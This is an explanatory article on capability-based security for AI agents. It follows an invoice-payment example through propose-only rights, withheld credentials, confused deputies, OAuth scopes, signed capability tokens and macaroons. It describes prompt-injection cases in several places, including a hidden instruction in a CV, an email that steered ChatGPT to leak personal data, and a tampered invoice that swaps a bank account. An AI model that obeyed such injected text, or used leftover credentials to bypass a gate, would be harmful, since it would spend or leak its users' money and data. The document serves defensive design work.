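# Capability-based security for AI agents: propose-only rights and withheld credentials

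## What does it mean for an AI agent to propose but not act?

An AI agent is a language model that reads data and requests actions through tools, such as programs that search a mailbox or pay a bill. Capability-based security limits what those requests can do. The agent may only submit a proposal, a structured request that has no outside effect until another component carries it out. A separate program keeps the keys to outside services and acts on a proposal only if a capability covers it. A capability is a narrow, unforgeable reference that names a resource and permits stated operations on it. A propose-only right is permission to submit proposals of a stated kind but not to execute them.

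In security, a capability is a permission, but AI developers use the word to mean an ability. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having "CB-1 capabilities", which concern the synthesis of known kinds of chemical and biological weapon. A model can have either one without the other. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a model instructed to act as a research analyst. The model may still be able to construct an order and request its execution, but neither that ability nor its assigned role gives it any authority to do so.

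### From text to a tool call

A company might use an agent to read supplier emails and propose payments. The company has approved two suppliers, A and B, and allows no payment above 5,000 euros. Supplier A emails a genuine invoice for 4,200 euros. A tampered version of that email gives a different bank account.

A language model produces only text, so the company's application has to connect that text to the bank. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the exchange in five steps. The application sends the model the prompt and a list of tools, each with a schema, which is a formal description of the fields a request must contain. The model returns a tool call, the application runs code with the call's arguments and then sends back the result, and the model gives a final answer or makes further calls. For the genuine invoice, the tool call would name the payment tool and give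 the supplier (A), the amount (4,200 euros) and an account number as arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that the model "never runs anything on its own" and that either the developer's code or Anthropic's servers perform the operation.

In a literal sense, every language model only proposes actions, and systems differ in how the application's code handles those proposals. In the simplest version of the loop, the application runs each call as it arrives, so a proposal takes effect within milliseconds. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes each call fit its schema, but this doesn't prevent fraud, because a payment to a thief has the same fields as a payment to supplier A.

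### Credentials and ambient authority

The bank requires a program to present a credential before it will move money. A credential is a secret, such as an API key (a string of characters that identifies a customer's software to a service), that the bank accepts as proof of authority. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal to replace such secrets with keys locked inside hardware, describes what agents get today as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets". A bearer secret works for whoever presents it. Anyone who reads an exportable secret can copy it and use it from another machine. If the secret is also broadly scoped, a key the company obtained to pay two suppliers could be used to pay anyone.

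Ambient authority is authority that a program can use merely because of who runs it, without naming the grant it relies on. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) lists what an agent in a cloud environment commonly inherits this way: keys and tokens in environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts), the right to run commands and change files, network access, and the ability to alter databases and configuration. The invoice agent gets these powers from the machine it runs on; nobody granted them for paying an invoice. When it pays under ambient authority, the request doesn't identify the permission behind it, so no component can check whether anyone intended that permission for this payment. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) points out that an agent's credentials also often stay valid for a whole session, and that a limit on time or on the number of calls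 cannot distinguish a legitimate call from an attacker's call within the same limit.

Agents often use more authority than they need, even when nobody is attacking them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios in which six agents each picked a more privileged tool in more than 30 per cent of cases when a less privileged one would have sufficed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends giving agents capabilities for a single task instead of ambient credentials. Each capability names its resource, the permitted operation, limits on the values, an expiry date and any approval it requires. For the invoice agent, that might mean permission to request payments to A or B from one company account, up to 5,000 euros each, until the end of the week.

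### Prompt injection

An agent that holds a key is dangerous mainly because of what it reads. In prompt injection, someone puts instructions in that data to change what the agent does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. He contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which prevent the database from treating the form's contents as commands. A language model has no equivalent protection, because it receives instructions and data as one stretch of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). David C concludes that there may never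 be a complete fix, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is induced to use it for someone who lacks it.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the fault as a mismatch of authority. The author of a web page has the right to decide what the page contains, but not what a visiting agent does. Likewise, Supplier A may put any sum it likes on an invoice, but it may not give orders to its customer's agent, and someone who has broken into A's mailbox has even less right to do so.

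Such attacks have worked on widely used products. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 email, written as a routine follow-up about staff restructuring, that steered ChatGPT towards sending an employee's name and address to an outside site. It succeeded half the time in testing with one user request. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports a flaw that the security firm Radware found in ChatGPT's connections to email and other services. Text invisible to people could make the assistant leak data before the user had seen the message. OpenAI patched the flaw in December 2025.

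How often injection succeeds now depends heavily on the model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces benchmark results in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2 per cent of cases with one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate within 15 attempts was 20.0 per cent. The security firm Gray Swan later published an independent tracker showing a much wider spread. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time. Suresh and Gao ran AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, with no gate between the agent and its tools. The attacker's action went through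 in 33.23 per cent of 949 attacked cases with GPT-5.4 and 45.63 per cent with the older GPT-4o.

The best of these numbers have encouraged some optimism. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, though Anthropic ran those tests itself. An invoice inbox is harder to defend than that figure suggests, because anyone who knows the address can write to it as often as they like. If the 2.0 per cent rate carried over to real inboxes, an attacker who made 15 attempts on each of a thousand companies would expect to succeed at about twenty.

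Another reason not to rely on the model's resistance to injected commands is that the email may not need to contain one. *CounterSteer* (2026) separates tool hijack, in which the attacker causes a call to a tool of the attacker's choosing, from parameter manipulation, in which the agent calls the right tool with an argument the attacker supplied. The tampered invoice is meant to cause the second, an ordinary payment with a wrong account number. An agent that faithfully copies the account number from a forged invoice has done what its user asked, so even a model with perfect resistance to injected commands could make this mistake.

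### Three powers

Paying an invoice involves three powers: choosing the action, authorizing it and executing it. An agent with a key can choose and execute the payment without a separate authorization step. Suresh and Gao describe this as a collapse of two decisions that security systems normally keep apart, selecting an action and determining whether anyone has authorized it.

A propose-only design restores the decision between proposal and execution, and takes execution away from the agent. It needs a trusted broker, which holds the credentials and uses them on the agent's behalf, and a trusted executor, which carries out accepted proposals. One program may serve as both.

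| Power | Agent holds the key | Agent has a propose-only right |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the payment | The agent | The agent |
| Authorizing it | Nobody decides on the individual payment; having the key is enough | An automatic policy check, a person, or both |
| Executing it | The agent, through its tools | The executor, with a credential that the broker holds |

Suppose the tampered email succeeds. The agent picks the attacker's account in either arrangement, because it chooses the account in both. If the agent holds the key, the bank receives a valid credential and pays. If the agent has a propose-only right, the attacker has so far obtained only a proposal that awaits a decision. That decision may still be wrong, since a check of only the supplier's name and the 5,000-euro limit would pass a tampered proposal with A as the supplier and 4,200 euros as the amount.

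Withholding the credential is therefore not enough, because an application can do so and still run every call the agent makes. An attacker then cannot steal the credential but can still have it used, which for a payment has much the same effect. GitHub's *Under the hood*, on the company's system for running agents in software projects, acknowledges that an agent without any secrets could still overwhelm a project's maintainers with pointless change requests. Authorization has to rest on something other than the agent's output. *AIRGuard* (2026) states the rule this way: "Data can inform; only authority can authorize." For example, an email can supply the amount of an invoice, but a claim in the same email that the finance director has approved the new account does not count as approval.

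### What may follow a proposal

A propose-only agent's proposals may go through automatic checks, human approval, or both, so the term does not imply that a person must approve them.

Suresh and Gao's system relies on automatic checks. People write the policy in advance, and at run time a program checks each proposed call against that policy and issues a short-lived capability if the call meets every condition. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) sets a separate requirement for each field of a proposal, so permission for one field doesn't count as permission for another. Under a scheme of this kind, the company could pay supplier A's genuine invoice overnight without waiting for a person to approve it.

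In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an agent can cause a consequential effect only through a gateway on a separate machine, which requires the user's approval. The user approves an effect by signing a description of it with a passkey, a cryptographic key on the user's own device. The user can also sign a grant that covers a limited number of later effects until it expires, so the gateway need not ask each time.

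Many designs combine automatic checks with case-by-case approval. OpenAI's software tries to detect when the agent in ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, then either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. *Bounded Agents* (2026) applies automatic rules to every action and requires separate approval for high-impact ones. The invoice company could have a program reject any payment above 5,000 euros and an accountant review only payments to accounts the company has never used.

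### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker can do and which components the defender relies on. Propose-only designs assume that the attacker may control the agent completely, including its choice of tool, the arguments and the accompanying explanation. *AID-Guard* (2026) assumes the adversary fully controls the agent and any subordinate agents, and does not rely on the model obeying its instructions. One advantage of designing for this case is that the limits on execution do not depend on how often prompt injection succeeds. They are the same for a model that attackers compromise 94 per cent of the time and one they compromise 2 per cent of the time, though the more vulnerable model will submit many more bad proposals.

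The broker, the executor and the policy, by contrast, count as trusted. Suresh and Gao also assume that the attacker cannot forge signatures or reach the tools without passing through the gate. The deployment has to enforce that last assumption. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a design for agents that manage cloud systems, requires that no agent hold standing credentials for changing live systems and that those systems accept changes only from the broker and the short sessions it opens. Emergency accounts for human staff are separate from the path the agent uses. In the invoice case, an old banking password in a file that the agent can read could let it bypass the gate.

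"Trusted" here means that the defence depends on a component, not that anyone has shown the component to be sound. In AID-Guard's prototype, the trusted components include the machine it runs on and the database that records which permissions remain. Suresh and Gao concede that their gate cannot make up for a policy that permits too much or relies on the wrong source. If a clerk enters the attacker's account number in the company's supplier records, and the policy relies on those records, the executor will pay the attacker as the policy directs. A gate on tool calls also cannot stop an attack whose goal is a piece of text. A steered agent can tell the accountant that supplier A has confirmed its new bank details without calling any tool.

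## How do capabilities differ from access control lists?

Most computer systems record permissions in access control lists (ACLs), each of which is kept with a resource and lists who may do what to it. Capabilities can record the same permissions, and many people regard the two as different ways of storing the same table. The difference matters most when a program acts for more than one party, as the invoice agent does when it spends the company's money based on a supplier's email.

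### The access matrix

The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the access matrix in 1971. It is a table with a row for each person or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in each cell. The invoice company's matrix might look like this, with a payment queue where proposals wait for a decision.

| | Invoice inbox | Supplier records | Payment queue | Bank account |
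|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Read | Read | Submit proposals | None |
| Executor | None | Read | Read accepted proposals | Pay |
| Accountant | Read | Read, change | Approve, reject | View balance |

The agent's propose-only right is the entry "submit proposals", together with the "none" beside it.

Storing the whole matrix is rarely practical. Anderson calculates in the *Access Control* chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering* that a bank with 50,000 staff and 300 applications would need 15 million entries. An ACL system stores each column with its resource, so the list for the supplier records would show that the agent and the executor may read them and that the accountant may also change them. A capability system stores each row with the person or program, so the agent would hold a list of three capabilities.

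### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls his account of it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler stored in a system directory called SYSX and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file called STAT in the same directory. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX, including BILL, the company's billing records.

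A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and requested permission to write there. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found that it was allowed to write to the file, and opened it. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

The compiler had authority from two sources. It ran with the customer's permissions, and it also had a licence from Tymshare, granted for writing statistics, that let it write to BILL. The customer had no right to change BILL and supplied only its name. The check passed because the request did not specify which authority the compiler was using, and the licence was enough.

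Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to put output in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to files there, and the programmers had written the output code before the name SYSX existed. Refusing only BILL would mean changing the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare did add a way for the compiler to state which authority it was using, so that a request to open BILL on the customer's authority would fail. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and the system had other kinds of authority besides access to files.

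A stricter ACL would not remove the fault either. Suppose Tymshare had replaced the licence with a single entry that let the compiler write to STAT and nothing else in SYSX. A customer who named BILL would fail, but one who named STAT could still make the compiler destroy the statistics, because the compiler needs permission to write to STAT for its own work. Hardy leaves the general proof as an exercise and reminds readers that STAT needs protection too.

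In his solution, Tymshare gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer passes it a capability for the output file instead of a file name. The compiler writes each kind of output through the matching capability. A customer without access to BILL or STAT has no capability for either file to pass, so knowing the file's name no longer helps. Because a capability both identifies a file and authorizes writing to it, the customer cannot tell the compiler which file to write to without also supplying the authority to write there.

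### The same fault in the invoice agent

An agent that holds the bank key is in the compiler's position. The account number in the tampered email identifies an account much as "BILL" identified a file. Anyone can write down an account number, whether or not they have a right to receive the company's money. If the agent sends money to that account, the bank's check passes, as the operating system's did, because the agent is using the company's authority, even though the thief chose the destination.

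The company can fix this by not taking account numbers from the agent. A trusted program creates one capability for proposing payments to supplier A and another for supplier B, and looks up each supplier's account number in the company's records. Every proposal has to use one of the two capabilities and has no field for an account number. After reading the tampered email, the agent may still propose paying A 4,200 euros, but the money goes to A's real account. If A does change banks, an accountant has to update the records, which takes time, and the thief would need to deceive the accountant instead of the agent.

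A language model cannot hold a capability as the compiler does, because it produces only text. The application around the model can keep the capabilities in a table and give the model labels for them, such as "payee 1" and "payee 2". Unix programs similarly refer to open files by numbers that point into a table only the operating system's kernel can change. An injected instruction might still make the model write "payee 2" instead of "payee 1", but if the model writes "payee 3", the proposal fails because the table has no such entry.

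A proposal also has to identify the capability it relies on. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) points out that a program with separate keys can still become a confused deputy if it tries each key until one works. An executor would make the same mistake if it took a payment request that named no capability and searched all of the agent's permissions for one that allowed the payment. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, proposes a protocol for agents in which every tool call includes the identifier of the capability that authorizes it.

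A permission to query several resources can bring back the fault that the customer exploited at Tymshare, because its holder must name the resource separately from the permission. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues describe this problem in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from an industry body called the Decentralized Identity Foundation. They recommend first deriving a permission for only the resource needed, then using that in the request. By this reasoning, the company should issue separate capabilities for A and B instead of one that covers both.

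### How programs obtain capabilities and pass them on

Most capability systems follow the object-capability model. In this model, a capability is a reference to an object, a piece of software that holds data and responds to messages. A program can send messages only to objects it has references to, and it can obtain a reference in only four ways.

A program can get a reference in four ways. The first is initial conditions, meaning that some references exist when the system starts. The company's set-up program might begin with references to the inbox, the supplier records and the payment queue. The second is parenthood, in which a program that creates an object gets the only reference to it. When the set-up program starts the agent, only the set-up program can reach the agent at first. The third is endowment, in which the creator gives some of its own references to the new object. The agent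 might start with read access to the inbox and a way to propose payments to A and B. The fourth is introduction, in which a program that can reach two objects sends one of them a reference to the other. If the company later approves supplier C, the accountant's software can send the agent a reference for proposing payments to C.

Under capability rules, a program cannot reach an object by looking up its name, so an agent that learns of a payroll file from an email gains no access to it. An administrator can also work out in advance what the agent could reach, because if no chain of references connects the agent to the payroll file, no series of messages can create one. Ordinary programming languages do not follow these rules. Any part of a Java program, for instance, can normally load a standard module and open files by name.

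Attenuation means deriving a weaker capability from a stronger one. The holder creates an intermediary that forwards only certain messages, then shares a reference to the intermediary instead of the original. Semgrep gives the example of a file system wrapper that permits only reading, and only in one folder. The company could likewise give the agent an intermediary to the payment queue that accepts only proposals for supplier A up to 5,000 euros. If the agent passes work to a second agent, it can add another intermediary with a limit of 500 euros. Setting that limit to 10,000 wouldn't let the second agent propose larger payments than the first, because the first intermediary would still reject anything above 5,000.

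Revocation can work through an intermediary too. In an example from Miller and colleagues, Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol but keep the power to withdraw it. She creates two linked forwarding objects. Bob's messages enter the first and pass through the second to Carol, and Alice keeps control of the second. When she tells it to stop forwarding, Bob still has his reference, but neither he nor anyone he has passed it to can use it to reach Carol. Redell described this method in 1974. With such a forwarder, the company could suspend payments to A as soon as it learned that someone had broken into A's mailbox.

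### Are the two models equivalent?

Miller and colleagues use the name "Equivalence Myth" for the view that ACLs and capabilities differ only in how they store the same information. They agree that the matrix, with ACLs as its columns and capability lists as its rows, can describe either kind of system at one moment. But they object that it leaves out the rules for changing the cells, and that two systems with different rules can develop very differently from the same starting point.

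"Capability Myths Demolished" identifies three differences between access control lists (ACLs) and capability systems. First, an ACL names users, so a program needs a separate set of names for resources. The name of a resource can then come from one party and the permission from another, which is the fault in Hardy's confused deputy story. Second, capability systems can give each running program its own permissions. ACLs need stable names, so most systems list user accounts in them, and every program runs with the full authority of its user's account. Third, the owner of a resource changes permissions by editing its ACL, whereas in a capability system each program manages the capabilities it holds.

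The first difference is the only one that no ACL system can remove. Miller and colleagues describe the other two as facts about existing systems, and they acknowledge that Lampson's matrix allows each running program to have its own row. A more detailed ACL system could therefore remove much of those two differences. But even the most detailed ACL would still let a customer destroy Tymshare's statistics by naming STAT.

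Part of the dispute comes from the word "capability", which people have used for several designs. Miller and colleagues distinguish three of them. In "capabilities as rows", a program has a list of permissions but does not have to specify which one it is using. In "capabilities as keys", a permission works like a door key that its holder can copy and give to anyone. The third design, object capabilities, follows the rules described above. The table gives four of the properties that Miller and colleagues use to compare these designs with ACLs.

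| | ACLs | Capabilities as rows | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does designating a resource always convey the authority to use it? | No | Unspecified | No | Yes |
| Must a program select the authority it uses? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can a running program create others with their own permissions? | Not in practice | Yes, in practice | Yes | Yes |
| Must two programs have a connection before one can pass authority to the other? | Unspecified | Unspecified | No | Yes |

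The keys column is important for AI agents because many agent designs express capabilities as signed data, which the holder can usually copy. Miller and colleagues put SPKI, an early system of signed certificates, in this category. They consider two criticisms often made of capabilities, that nobody can stop them from spreading or revoke them once they have spread, false for object capabilities but true for the keys model. A designer who uses signed tokens therefore cannot assume the guarantees of object capabilities. Miller still used this classification in *Comparing capability systems* (2026), a mailing-list discussion with Karp, and treated it as separate from how a system implements its capabilities.

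In a mailing-list post about the paper, Gutmann (2015) complained that anyone can "demolish" myths by choosing examples carefully and proposing theoretical solutions that may not work in practice. This criticism is unfair to the part about confinement, the ability to stop authority from spreading. Hardy's company developed an operating system, KeyKOS, that did confine programs, and Miller and colleagues quote Karger acknowledging this, though he had otherwise doubted that capability systems could do it. Gutmann has a stronger case on adoption. Anderson mentions a telephone-switch controller and IBM's AS/400 computers as commercial capability systems, but ACLs remain the basic mechanism in Linux, macOS, Android and iOS. Hardy reports that his company's capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent ACL systems and performed excellently, though he was describing his employer's product.

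### What access control lists do better

With an ACL, the company can read one list to see who may change its supplier records. Anderson says that in a capability system it can be hard to find out which users have access to a file, which is a problem when investigating an incident or preparing evidence.

The company can also take an accountant off the list for the supplier records with one edit. If she leaves the company, finding every list that includes her name would be tedious, so administrators usually cancel her password or login token instead. This works because every ACL check depends on knowing who she is. A capability that works for whoever holds it would remain valid after the cancellation unless someone revoked it separately.

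The third advantage is that ACLs already exist. Bucci and colleagues note that most older services authorize requests by checking the requester's identity. Administrators also know how to run such systems. Lecture slides from Purdue University state that capabilities can resolve the confused deputy problem, but raise the questions of whether they blur the roles of programmers and system administrators and how one user would share files with another.

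Users can share access through introduction, at least if they already have a connection. For reviewing and removing access, Gligor's *Review and Revocation of Access Privileges Distributed Through Capabilities* proposes that the system keep a graph of how each capability has spread, out of reach of the programs that copy it. Forwarders allow revocation without a graph, but only if someone sets them up before sharing the access. Some researchers had claimed to prove that capability systems could not support revocation. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* attributes this claim to an analysis that considered only the arrangement of permissions and ignored other ways of controlling access.

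ACL revocation can also be delayed. A Unix program that has already opened a file can keep using it for some time after the owner withdraws permission. Anderson describes the open file as effectively a capability, and says that large systems use such shortcuts because instant revocation everywhere would require too many resources.

The case for ACLs is weaker when the users are AI agents. An agent may exist for only a few seconds, and Bucci and colleagues think it impractical to create and delete ACL entries at that rate. They expect tool servers to rely instead on a longer-lived identity, such as that of the person who gave the agent its task. The agent could then do everything that person can do. ACLs also record little about delegation. If Alice adds Carol to a list because Bob asked her to, the log shows Alice's change but not Bob's request.

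Capabilities have their own weakness when used by AI agents. Bucci and colleagues doubt that a language model can keep a secret, and all the kinds of capability they consider for agents depend on secrets. One idea in their draft is to leave the secrets with a broker without AI.

A company can use both models. An ACL could record which accountants may approve suppliers, while the agent receives a capability for each approved supplier. Hardy warned that systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes lost more from the combined disadvantages than they gained, and he wanted capabilities to be the foundation. The invoice company cannot rebuild its bank's software, so it will have to use both.

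### OAuth scopes and the Gmail example

Many online services already let users grant an application limited access to an account. They often use OAuth, a standard under which the user approves the application's request and the service issues the application a token. The request includes one or more scopes, which specify the kinds of access requested. For example, a scope can allow an application to read email but not send it.

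An application can request only the scopes that the service has defined, which tend to be broad. A scope for sending email typically allows any message to any recipient, so the agent still has to name the recipient separately, as with the broad grants that Bucci and colleagues criticise. Semgrep adds that OAuth can establish whether a user may use a server, but not whether an operation triggered by a particular prompt should have access to a particular resource.

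An email draft suits a propose-only design because the agent writes the message and a person decides whether to send it. The invoice agent might draft a note asking supplier A to confirm a change of bank details, and an accountant would check it. The company would want a scope that allows drafting but not sending.

Google's developer documentation lists 14 scopes for Gmail, and none allows writing drafts without also allowing sending. The documentation describes `gmail.compose` as "Manage drafts and send emails". The broader `gmail.modify` scope and full mailbox access also include sending, and a scope for add-ons allows both drafting and sending while the user is interacting with the add-on. Google does offer a scope for sending, `gmail.send`, whose description does not mention access to drafts. Nylas, which sells software for connecting applications to mailboxes, also lists `gmail.compose`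 as the scope required for reading and writing drafts and says it works for sending too.

This is Google's choice, not a limit of OAuth. For scheduled messages in Microsoft mailboxes, Nylas requires the `Mail.Send` permission in addition to `Mail.ReadWrite`, which suggests that Microsoft separates sending from other changes to a mailbox.

A Gmail token that lets an agent write drafts also lets it send them. Telling the agent to write only drafts doesn't restrict the token. Enforcing a propose-only right requires a broker that keeps the token, creates drafts and refuses to send them. *Fine-grained HTTP permissions for AI agents* (2026), from the AI company Imbue, describes the company's tool Latchkey, which can impose such limits when a service's own scopes are missing or too coarse. Latchkey checks each web request against rules the user has written. For example, a rule can let an agent add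 new notes to a note-taking service but not read or change existing ones. Imbue says these rules are mainly for preventing accidents. To protect against an actively malicious agent, it recommends combining them with a separate gateway and an isolated environment for the agent.

### Bad choices within a grant

Suppose the company has set all of this up correctly. The agent can read the inbox and the supplier records, and it can propose payments of up to 5,000 euros to A and B. A malicious email cannot make it propose a payment to a thief's account or open the payroll file. But because the company has granted authority for payments to A and B within that limit, the email can still make the agent propose 4,900 euros for an invoice of 4,200, a second payment for the same invoice, or a payment to B for goods that came from A.

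Object capabilities don't stop an agent from being tricked into misusing the access it has, although Semgrep claims they leave "no confused deputies". In Semgrep's example, an agent with permission to read a folder of quarterly reports finds an instruction in one of them to delete all files. The attempt fails because the agent has no capability for deleting anything. But the same report could instead contain an instruction to misstate the company's results in the summary, which the agent could do with read access alone.

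Miller and colleagues make the more limited claim that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs, and that separate keys protect the compiler only as long as it uses each one for its intended purpose. Tymshare's programmers could write that rule into the compiler once and test it. A language model chooses which key to use each time it reads an invoice, and whoever wrote the invoice can influence that choice.

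## How is a capability token issued, narrowed and checked?

Object capabilities work within a single system, where trusted software controls every reference. If the invoice company runs its agent, the program that checks proposals and the executor on separate machines, the permission has to travel between them as data, which someone could copy or try to alter. A capability token is a capability written as signed data, with limits such as the permitted action and resource, an expiry time and the number of uses. The signature exposes any alteration, but preventing misuse of copies requires other measures.

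### What a token contains

In Suresh and Gao's AgentCap system, a policy engine issues a 13-field token for each tool call it approves, and a gateway in front of the tools checks the token.

| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identifying the token | Token identifier; reference to the log entry for the decision to issue it |
| Who may use it | Agent; session |
| What it permits | Action; resource; declared intent |
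| How long and how often | Time of issue; expiry; number of calls |
| Circumstances of issue | The agent's trust score; permissions it must already hold; groups of permissions it may not combine |

The policy engine signs these fields with Ed25519, a public-key signature scheme. Only the engine has the private key that produces signatures, but any program with the matching public key can verify them. The gateway can therefore check that a token is genuine without contacting the engine.

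Suresh and Gao give a sample rule for bank transfers. A token issued under it lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The agent must declare one of two purposes, paying a bill or sending a payment, and must already have permission to read the account balance.

### Seven conditions for issuing it

The agent submits its proposed call, the arguments and a declared intent. AgentCap issues a token only if all of these conditions hold:

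1. AgentCap has not confined the agent to a sandbox for earlier misbehaviour.
2. The requested capability is in the catalogue that the developers wrote.
3. Protected arguments, such as the payee, have support from a trusted source and not only from text like an email.
4. The rules allow the declared intent for this capability.
5. The agent's trust score reaches the required minimum.
6. The agent holds valid tokens for every prerequisite, all from the same session.
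7. The new token would not create a forbidden combination with others the agent holds in that session.

The check on intent is weaker than it sounds, because the model supplies the intent. An agent steered by a tampered email can declare that it is paying a bill. Suresh and Gao acknowledge this and use the check only to stop an agent from taking a token issued for one declared purpose and using it for another.

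The trust score starts at 0.8 by default. Each refusal or other anomaly cuts it by 30 per cent, and each normal outcome moves it 1 per cent of the way towards 1. Three anomalies in a row reduce it to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses permission to change anything after the second anomaly and goes into the sandbox after the third.

The sample rule for transfers requires a score of at least 0.8. With these defaults, a single refusal would leave the agent at 0.56, and it would need 79 normal outcomes to qualify again. An attacker who couldn't steal any money could still halt the company's payments by sending one email that provokes a bad proposal.

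### What the gateway checks

When an agent presents a token with a call, the gateway verifies the token's signature and confirms that it names that agent. It also checks that the token has not expired or been revoked, has calls left, and matches the call's action and resource.

The gateway has to count the calls made with each token, because the signed text never changes and a used token looks exactly like an unused one. If a company has two gateways, they have to share the count, or a single-use token will work once at each. Revocation also needs a shared record, because a revoked token still looks valid.

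None of the 13 fields holds a payee or an amount. The policy engine examines the arguments before it issues the token, but the gateway compares only the action and resource. A token issued for a transfer to supplier A would also match a transfer to a thief if the arguments changed in between. AgentCap relies on a trusted wrapper around the agent's tools to request the token and pass on the call, and this wrapper should keep the arguments the same. That assumption is reasonable when the two steps happen milliseconds apart on software the company controls, but less so if the agent carries the token itself or the proposal waits overnight for approval.

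### Passing a token to another agent

An agent may hand part of its work to a second agent, along with some of its authority. Suresh and Gao allow this only if the second agent's token meets five conditions, written here with a prime for the new token:

- a′ = a and r′ = r (the action and resource stay the same)
- b′ ≤ b and e′ ≤ e (the number of calls and the expiry are no greater)
- d′ < d (the remaining depth, meaning how many more times agents may pass the token on, is strictly smaller)

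Suppose the invoice agent has a token for five calls that expires at noon and has a remaining depth of 2. It can give a second agent a token for three calls that expires at 11:50 and has a depth of 1. The second agent can give a third agent a token with a depth of 0, which the third agent can't delegate further. AgentCap rejects a request for six calls as malformed.

Each agent that delegates authority signs the new token. The gateway traces the chain from the last token back to the original, checking each token's signature, its limits and whether it has been revoked. Revoking one token therefore disables every token derived from it. In Suresh and Gao's controlled tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

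The rule is stricter than attenuation requires because it keeps the resource fixed. An agent that may request payments to A or B cannot give a helper permission for A alone. The conditions also cannot enforce a total on their own, because each one compares a new token only with its parent. An agent with one call could give one call to each of two helpers without breaking any condition. To prevent a double payment, the gateway has to count every helper's calls against the original token's limit.

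### Macaroons

*AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, points out that only the authorization server can narrow a token's scopes in OAuth. A standard extension lets a program exchange its token for a narrower one, but *CAPMAS* (2026), a delegation system for groups of agents, objects that this requires a network request each time one agent delegates to another.

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a signature. The service that issues it keeps a secret root key.

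The signature uses HMAC, a function that combines a key with a message to produce a short string. Anyone with the key can compute the string, but the string does not reveal the key. The service starts the chain with the identifier, and each caveat adds a link:

- sig₀ = HMAC(root key, identifier)
- sig₁ = HMAC(sig₀, caveat 1)
- sig₂ = HMAC(sig₁, caveat 2)

In general, sigᵢ = HMAC(sigᵢ₋₁, caveat i), and the macaroon includes only the last signature.

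Suppose the invoice company's payment service issues a macaroon with the caveat "payee is A or B" and the signature sig₁. A program that holds this macaroon can limit an agent to small payments. It appends the caveat "amount at most 500 euros", computes sig₂ using sig₁ as the key, and gives the agent the longer macaroon with sig₂ in place of sig₁. When the agent presents the macaroon, the payment service recomputes the chain of signatures from its root key and compares the result with sig₂.

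The agent can add a third caveat in the same way, because it has sig₂. To remove the 500-euro limit, it would need sig₁, which it cannot compute from sig₂. If it deletes the caveat and keeps sig₂, the service computes sig₁ and finds that it doesn't match sig₂. Changing "500" to "5,000" fails for the same reason. Adding the caveat "amount at most 10,000 euros" doesn't raise the limit either, because every caveat has to hold.

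López-Alt (2013), in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, proved this formally. In the proof, an attacker can collect many macaroons, choosing their identifiers and caveats, and pool them with accomplices. The attacker wins by producing a valid macaroon that is neither one of those collected nor an extension of one. The chance of this is negligible if the underlying function is secure.

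The proof doesn't help if the agent has already seen the wider macaroon. An agent that adds a limit to its own macaroon still has the earlier signature, so it can use the version without that limit. The company's trusted software therefore has to add the limits before the agent receives the macaroon.

A caveat can also require proof from another service, such as proof that the company's approval service has accepted a payment. Whoever adds this caveat creates a new key and puts two encrypted copies in the macaroon, one for the approval service and one for the payment service. The approval service uses the key to issue a second macaroon as proof, perhaps valid for only a minute, and the payment service uses its copy to verify that proof. The two services need no direct relationship. The holder ties the proof to the original macaroon before sending it, so a dishonest recipient can't reuse the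 proof elsewhere.

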